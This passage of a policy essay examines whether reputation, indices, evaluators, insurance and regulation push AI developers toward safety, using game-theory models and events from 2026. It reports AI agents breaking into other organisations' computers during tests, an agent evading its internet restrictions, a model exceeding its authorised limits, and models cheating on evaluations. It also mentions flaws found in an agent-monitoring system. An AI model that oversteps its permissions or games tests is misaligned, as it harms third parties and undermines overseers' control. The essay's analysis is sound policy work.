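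*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the reputation of regulators instead. In its model, users, developers and regulators each gain 4, before their own costs, when a user adopts a safe product. A regulator saves money by not enforcing the rules, so it always does better not to enforce them if users adopt AI regardless of the regulator's reputation. If users adopt only when the regulator has a good reputation, it loses the 4 by not enforcing the rules, so it enforces them as long as this costs less than 4.

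The simulations fit this calculation. Discerning users brought about effective regulation, safe development and widespread trust when regulation cost 0.5, but not when it cost 5. Developers save 0.5 by skipping safety work and face a fine of 1.5, so if all users are discerning, more than a third of regulators must be effective to make safety worthwhile.

Alalawi and colleagues also tried paying regulators for each unsafe developer they caught. Once developers complied, regulators had nobody to catch and stopped checking, so unsafe development came back. Discerning users avoid this problem because a regulator keeps its income only if it keeps its reputation. But if regulation is very expensive and even unsafe AI does users some good, discerning users lose that benefit while they wait for a regulator they can trust.

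These results assume that everyone can see an accurate record of each regulator's work at no cost. Alalawi and colleagues point out that evaluating the most advanced models takes expensive computing power and scarce experts, so the high-cost case may be the realistic one. They also say their model doesn't let users choose between AI systems and doesn't fully capture the race between companies.

### What makes a developer cooperate

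None of the three models with an audience lets one developer overtake another. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at or with OpenAI, started from the race itself. They list five factors that make a developer more willing to invest in safety:

- High trust: it is more confident that others will invest too.
- Shared upside: it expects to gain more if everyone invests.
- Low exposure: it expects to lose less if it is the only one to invest.
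- Low advantage: it expects to gain less if it is the only one to cut corners.
- Shared downside: it expects to do worse if everyone cuts corners.

A reputation system can most easily reduce the advantage of skipping safety work. In the simplified race with a 50 percent risk, a developer earns 150 if it alone skips safety work and 100 if both developers do it. If skipping it also lost the developer customers worth 60, it would earn only 90, so it would prefer to do the safety work when its rival does.

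A developer still has to trust its rival to be careful. If customers punish both developers for skipping safety work, each loses 60 and earns 15, and a developer should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that its rival will be. But customers who depend on AI may not be able to punish both. If they buy from whichever developer is least bad, two equally careless developers lose nothing and still earn 75 each, and the required chance rises to 88 percent. Reputation thus has little effect on the shared downside unless customers are willing to do without AI, as users in the media models are.

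Exposure is also hard to change. A careful developer that falls behind in this race earns nothing, whatever its reputation. Even if it earned 30 from customers who stayed because they respected its caution, it would still need to be 82 percent confident that its rival would also be careful. Customers who pay more for safe products can increase the shared upside, but only if they can tell which products are safe.

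Reputation could do more to build trust, because a reliable record lets developers check whether their rivals keep their promises. Askell and colleagues argue that openness about plans and actions can start a virtuous circle, in which companies that trust others become more trusted in return. Distrust can spread in the same way. They also warn that the line between responsible and irresponsible development may be unclear. If two companies disagree about how much testing is enough, each may sincerely record that the other cheated.

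The weakest point is what customers know and care about. Askell and colleagues note that customers can't inspect a complex model themselves, and that waiting for accidents could be catastrophic. Much of the harm may also fall on outsiders, as with the bootmaker's pollution, and if customers don't react to that harm, s is zero.

Drug companies also want to be first, but according to Askell and colleagues, regulation, liability and customers together already penalize them for unsafe products. The deterrent effect of an immediate fine doesn't depend on δ. At δ = 0.5, even losing every customer would not deter a shortcut worth 10, but a fine of 20 with a 50 percent chance of discovery would be just enough. The fine has to come before the race is over, though, and the company has to be able to pay it. Askell and colleagues expect that if AI progress comes in sudden leaps, rules that apply before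 a system is built or released will work better than customers' reactions or lawsuits.

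## What reputation has done to AI developers' conduct

Models of an AI race don't show whether real customers, employees and governments would punish a careless developer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Customers and investors don't seem to have punished either company much. Governments reacted more strongly, but disagreed about what counts as good conduct.

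### What developers disclose about themselves

Most of the record comes from the developers, and laws now require some of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy rules in California and the European Union. It describes how the company assesses the risk that its models will help with cyberattacks or weapons, manipulate people or escape control. Outsiders can learn from a document like this what a company intends to do, but not whether it did it.

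In an earlier account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that it scores each risk before and after adding safeguards, and checks that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model. But employees may use a model for months before its release, and a record that starts at release leaves out that period. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before such use becomes widespread instead of afterwards.

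The worst incidents of the year came to light because a victim noticed one of them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts the wave of similar admissions that followed. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. OpenAI disclosed further incidents from outside evaluators' tests of its models.

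Anthropic may have found its breaches only because it searched its own logs in response to the news from OpenAI. Admitting a failure may also have been easier just after a competitor had admitted a worse one. Some of these breaches went unreported for up to three months, and they might have gone unreported for longer if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside a company can find problems that it has missed or would rather not publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies then signed agreements with evaluators. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a smaller version that OpenAI had already tried that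 summer.

| | OpenAI with METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July–August 2026 | Announced October 2026 | Announced November 2026 |
| Evaluators on site | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| What the public gets | A broad summary | METR's risk assessments | Two reports |
| What the company can remove | Sensitive information | Narrowly defined passages | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
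| Can the evaluators object publicly to what was removed? | No | Yes | Yes |

METR, Redwood and Apollo all test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The two researchers in the summer pilot found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but they did not verify this.

The last row of the table may matter more than the number of evaluators. If readers know that a company removed a passage, they can allow for the omission or assume the worst, but otherwise they can't tell a report missing its most worrying page from a reassuring one.

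Evaluators had to bargain for these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published the conditions it thought all developers should accept, including private interviews with staff. METR's reputation gave it some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a credible report has few other evaluators to choose from.

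Anthropic's agreement still doesn't let evaluators see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of its models. Only METR has the full access the agreement allows. A second evaluator, SecureBio, is checking one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, so evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does, and an evaluator that hopes to be chosen again may hesitate to embarrass the company.

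NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way, though it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm. Another of the four evaluators, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

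Six evaluators may be too few to make good use of even full access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security specialist who points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

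### How outsiders grade developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, publishes its index twice a year and says openly that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A (4 points) to F (0 points) in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June.

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. A year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic had scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76.

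These changes are small. If the score gives equal weight to each of the seven experts and six areas, one expert who raises one grade by a full letter adds 1/42 of a point, or about 0.024. Anthropic's improvement over the year was less than that. Google DeepMind's was equivalent to about ten such grade increases, which is harder to attribute to one expert's mood. But the experts choose their own weights and their individual grades are secret, so outsiders can't check why a score changed.

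According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the experts relied mainly on published policies, research and company disclosures, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. A company that works carefully but publishes little will therefore get a worse grade than it deserves. Mistral, which came last and hadn't answered the survey, objected that the index doesn't suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify.

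The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities compile, measures only what companies disclose. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that a company earns one point for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can opt out. It can earn this point without collecting fewer pages. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

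Most of the leading AI developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that a middling score is enough to spare a company bad publicity, while a top score would bring too little benefit to justify the effort. If so, an index can discourage the worst conduct but, unlike partner choice, gives few companies a reason to excel.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had kept the safety commitments they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, but the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting models against theft, the average was 17 percent. These scores depend on public evidence, however, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail.

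Testing the models avoids this dependence on paperwork. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 tests, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In a test of how often models cheat to get a good score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. But two other Google models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions, so a customer worried about cheating would rank the companies differently from one worried about hijacking.

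As with ESG ratings, the indices and the tracker disagree partly because they cover different things. A company can do well on governance and badly on tests of how easily its models are fooled, or the reverse. The ratings would be more useful if customers knew which of the two each one measures.

### A withdrawn pledge and an unchanged grade

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, reported that month that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. By the summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Experts complained of a "moving goalpost".

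Yet Anthropic kept first place, with almost the same score as a year earlier. The experts may have marked it down for backing away from its pledge and up for other things, such as its tests for deceptive models. Its competitors had backed away too, so customers who wanted a developer with a firm pledge could not easily have switched to one.

Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because of competition: if it stopped regardless of what others did, it could lose the market to a less careful company. It may also have expected no penalty for dropping the pledge, or it may no longer have believed it would keep the promise and preferred to admit this openly. All three explanations may be true, and each suggests that Anthropic's reputation mattered less to it than its competitive position.

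A promise that depends on competitors can still be useful, as in a stag hunt, if the condition is the right one. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead, so if every developer promised to pause only when it had such a lead, at most one would be bound at any time, and none would be in a close race. A promise to pause if the others also pause would bind all of them at once.

### The summer intrusions and the customers

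After the intrusions, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September account. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its 31 August post. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

Customers don't seem to have forced these pauses. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, puts its revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. The two figures may count revenue differently, but they make a large loss of business after the company's admission on 30 July unlikely. OpenAI's revenue reportedly grew even faster, from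 a rate of over $40 billion a year in mid-August to nearly $70 billion in late September. Axios quoted unnamed sources for the second figure.

This doesn't prove that customers were indifferent. Demand for AI was rising so quickly that both companies could have lost business over the incidents and still grown. Large customers may also need months to switch. To measure how much business the incidents lost them, researchers would have to compare these companies with similar ones that had no incidents. There are few of those, because so many developers admitted to incidents.

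There are good reasons to expect a small penalty, though. The agents had harmed third parties, and British financial firms suffered no reputational loss for harming third parties. Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI might have chosen Anthropic, which had just disclosed breaches of its own. Some buyers may have taken the intrusions as evidence that the agents were capable.

So the pauses probably had other causes. An agent that ignores its limits can damage the company that runs it, which gives a developer a reason to stop and fix it even if nobody else finds out. Both companies also faced possible lawsuits and new laws. Their reputation with governments may have mattered more than their reputation with customers, but the timing of the pauses fits all of these explanations equally well.

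### Staff, investors, insurers and suppliers

Employees can see conduct that customers can't, and a developer needs its employees more than it needs any one customer. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week in February 2026. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, left in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz) notes that Coxon later pledged to donate his shares in the company.

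When an employee resigns, the developer loses a skilled worker and gets some bad publicity. But the people who care most about safety are the most likely to leave, so those who remain may object less to the next shortcut. Resignations would be a stronger penalty if good candidates then refused to apply, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

Companies can also make it risky to speak up. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it gave no good public explanation. The company may have had legitimate reasons it couldn't disclose, but other employees can't know whether it did, and some may decide to keep quiet.

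Investors showed no sign of alarm. In late September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, so researchers will now be able to estimate its reputational penalty for each incident from its share price, as Karpoff and Lott did for fraud.

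Insurers reacted to AI in general more than to any developer's conduct. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from business policies. An exclusion that applies to everyone gives no company a reason to be more careful. The nuclear companies' insurer, by contrast, charged more for badly run plants.

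Rönn's plan relies on chip suppliers, but there is no public sign that any has refused to serve a developer because of its safety record. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by the end of the year Congress was investigating whether chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier, had reached China through another company. That makes Nvidia an unlikely enforcer of good conduct.

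### Governments with different standards

The American defence department, a customer of Anthropic, banned the company in 2026 over disagreements about AI safety, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department apparently objected to such limits, not to carelessness.

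The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". One audience thus punished the company for restricting military use, and another criticised it for allowing too much. Reputation can't steer a company towards either kind of conduct if the audiences that matter to it use opposite assessment rules.

The ban is also a doubtful example of a reputation effect. The department was rejecting the terms on which Anthropic offered its models, which it could have done without knowing anything about the company's past. Reputation would have played a part if other customers had then rewarded Anthropic for standing firm or avoided it for being difficult. Anthropic's revenue grew afterwards, but it would probably have grown anyway.

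In June, the government also stopped Anthropic from releasing its most powerful model, Mythos, to foreigners for about two and a half weeks. That decision was about what the model could do, so a more careful company with an equally powerful model might have faced the same order.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so that disclosure can't have started it. The investigation therefore isn't clearly a case of a penalty spreading from one company to its competitors, as happened in the chemical industry after Bhopal. The commission may have been worried about AI products in general or about earlier conduct, though the intrusions could still have made the investigation broader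 or more urgent.

In November, California sued a single developer, OpenAI, citing 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit against one company gives its competitors a reason to avoid similar incidents, while an investigation of the whole industry burdens careful and careless developers alike. But such a lawsuit may also discourage disclosure, because the incidents a company reports can become evidence against it.

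Companies may also fear voters. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI development, and 67 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Few of these people can punish a particular developer, and many use its products, but they can elect politicians who regulate all developers. Each developer's conduct therefore affects rules that its competitors will also have to follow.

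### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters cited, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Competitors were releasing new models every few weeks, so holding this one back put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Concern for its reputation may explain why OpenAI held the model back, but the company might have done so even without public scrutiny. After a summer of intrusions, another incident would have confirmed people's worst suspicions about OpenAI, and the company was about to sign a safety agreement at the White House. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Businesses don't want an agent that changes files it was told to leave alone, and OpenAI could be liable for the damage.

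The delay was also short, as OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test, though this doesn't show whether it stays within its limits. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found it intelligent but less useful in many ways. If OpenAI gave up some usefulness to make the model more obedient, it accepted a loss that customers would notice immediately for a benefit that most of them would never see. But the model could also have become less useful for unrelated reasons.

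### A race to the top or a better image

Supporters of public comparison hope that companies will compete to be the safest. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter wants his tracker to start a "race to the top". The agreements with evaluators are the best evidence that this can happen. Altman made his pledge in response to Amodei's, and both companies then let outside evaluators in, though no law required it. OpenAI's summer pilot did not allow public objections, but its November agreement with Apollo does, as does Anthropic's agreement with METR.

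Lower-ranked companies improved too. In December 2025, Meta was among the developers that received "some of the worst grades possible" for existential safety (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). By summer 2026, it had published a fuller safety framework and risen from sixth to fourth place overall. But a European code and new American laws also required large developers to publish such frameworks, so Meta may have been preparing to comply with those rules.

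OpenAI's agreements can also support the view that companies mainly protect their image. Altman got credit in September for promising what Amodei had promised, and the narrower terms came out two months later, when fewer people were paying attention. By then OpenAI was describing the evaluations as part of its commitments under the White House agreement and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. When a promise brings immediate praise and can be reduced later, a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one.

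The index contains some of the best evidence for this view. Its experts found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on new laws. They also found that five companies published or expanded their safety frameworks while four weakened their promises to pause. A few employees can write a framework in a few months, but a pause could put a company behind its competitors.

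If developers were improving only their image, they would do more of what is easy and visible and less of what is difficult. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits this, though the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception. Comparison between companies has made them more open, but there is much less evidence that it has made them slow down when safety required it. A similar pattern appeared under Responsible Care.

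Openness could even speed up the race. OpenAI recently published several years of figures on how well its basic models predict text, and suggested that such figures could help the industry control its pace. Competitors can also use the figures to see how far ahead OpenAI is, which can make a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### What a workable scheme would need

The record would have to cover failures that companies would prefer to hide, including those before a model's release. Developers could be required to report serious incidents, and penalized more for hiding an incident than for having one. Evaluators would need enough staff to check the reports, and developers shouldn't choose their own evaluators, for the same reason that factories in Gujarat shouldn't choose their own auditors.

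To judge developers' records, outsiders need rules that the developers know in advance. The Future of Life Institute's experts advise several companies to set measurable limits, so that anyone can tell when a model has exceeded one. Two evaluators with the same evidence should then reach the same verdict, which would make it harder for a supplier or customer to cite whichever verdict suits them.

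Consequences are currently the weakest part of reputation systems for AI developers, because few customers are willing or able to punish a developer. Four kinds of proposal would penalize developers in other ways.

Large buyers could require a recent independent evaluation before they consider any offer. A buyer gives up little if several developers qualify, because it can still choose the best one. If only one qualifies, the buyer has to pay whatever that developer asks or drop the requirement. The defence department's ban on Anthropic also shows that a powerful buyer may want fewer restrictions, so someone with responsibilities beyond a single department would need to set the procurement rules.

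Insurance could reward care before anything goes wrong. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and the yearly chance of one is 1 percent at a careful developer and 3 percent at a careless one. Fair premiums would be $100 million and $300 million, so the careful developer would save $200 million a year. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and a developer has no reason to insure against claims that nobody could collect. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Insurers would then have to take the larger danger into account.

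A risk bond works even when a developer cares too little about the future for reputation to deter it. The developer deposits money with an independent body and loses it if evaluators find that it broke the rules. In the earlier race, where a shortcut was worth 10 and half of all shortcuts were discovered, a bond of 20 would deter shortcuts just as a fine of 20 did. Reputation reduces the bond needed. If being caught also costs the developer a fifth of its future profit, a loss worth 9 at δ = 0.9, a bond of 11 is enough.

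In a race with a single winner, where the shortcut was worth 60, the bond would have to be 120, or about 67 if evaluators caught 90 percent of shortcuts. A bond is paid in advance, so unlike a fine, it is still available if the developer goes bankrupt, and an honest developer gets it back with interest. But the body that holds the bond has to decide whether to return it before the race is over, and the developer will dispute every decision.

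The fourth proposal is a market in regulators, described in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set the results they want, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. They could also compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did, so governments would have to check their results and revoke the licences of those that let dangerous models through.

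None of this is in place yet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that under the White House agreement, six companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "nonbinding". The agreement improves the record of companies' conduct, but a company that misses a deadline risks only damage to its reputation.

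Three bills in Congress would go further, each creating a new federal regulator that could block dangerous models. Two of them, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent organisations to check the models, similar to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put the government's own evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders, whom customers have little reason to protect. Rules that apply to all developers would also avoid the antitrust problem they face if they agree among themselves to hold back.

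The SAFE AI Act could also slow the race, because it would let the government limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. A slower race gives developers more years to benefit from a good reputation, which raises δ, and every reputational penalty depends on δ. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, while OpenAI replaced its shelved model in less than two months. The president can also veto any of these bills, and Wiblin doubts that Congress could find the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto without weakening the rules.
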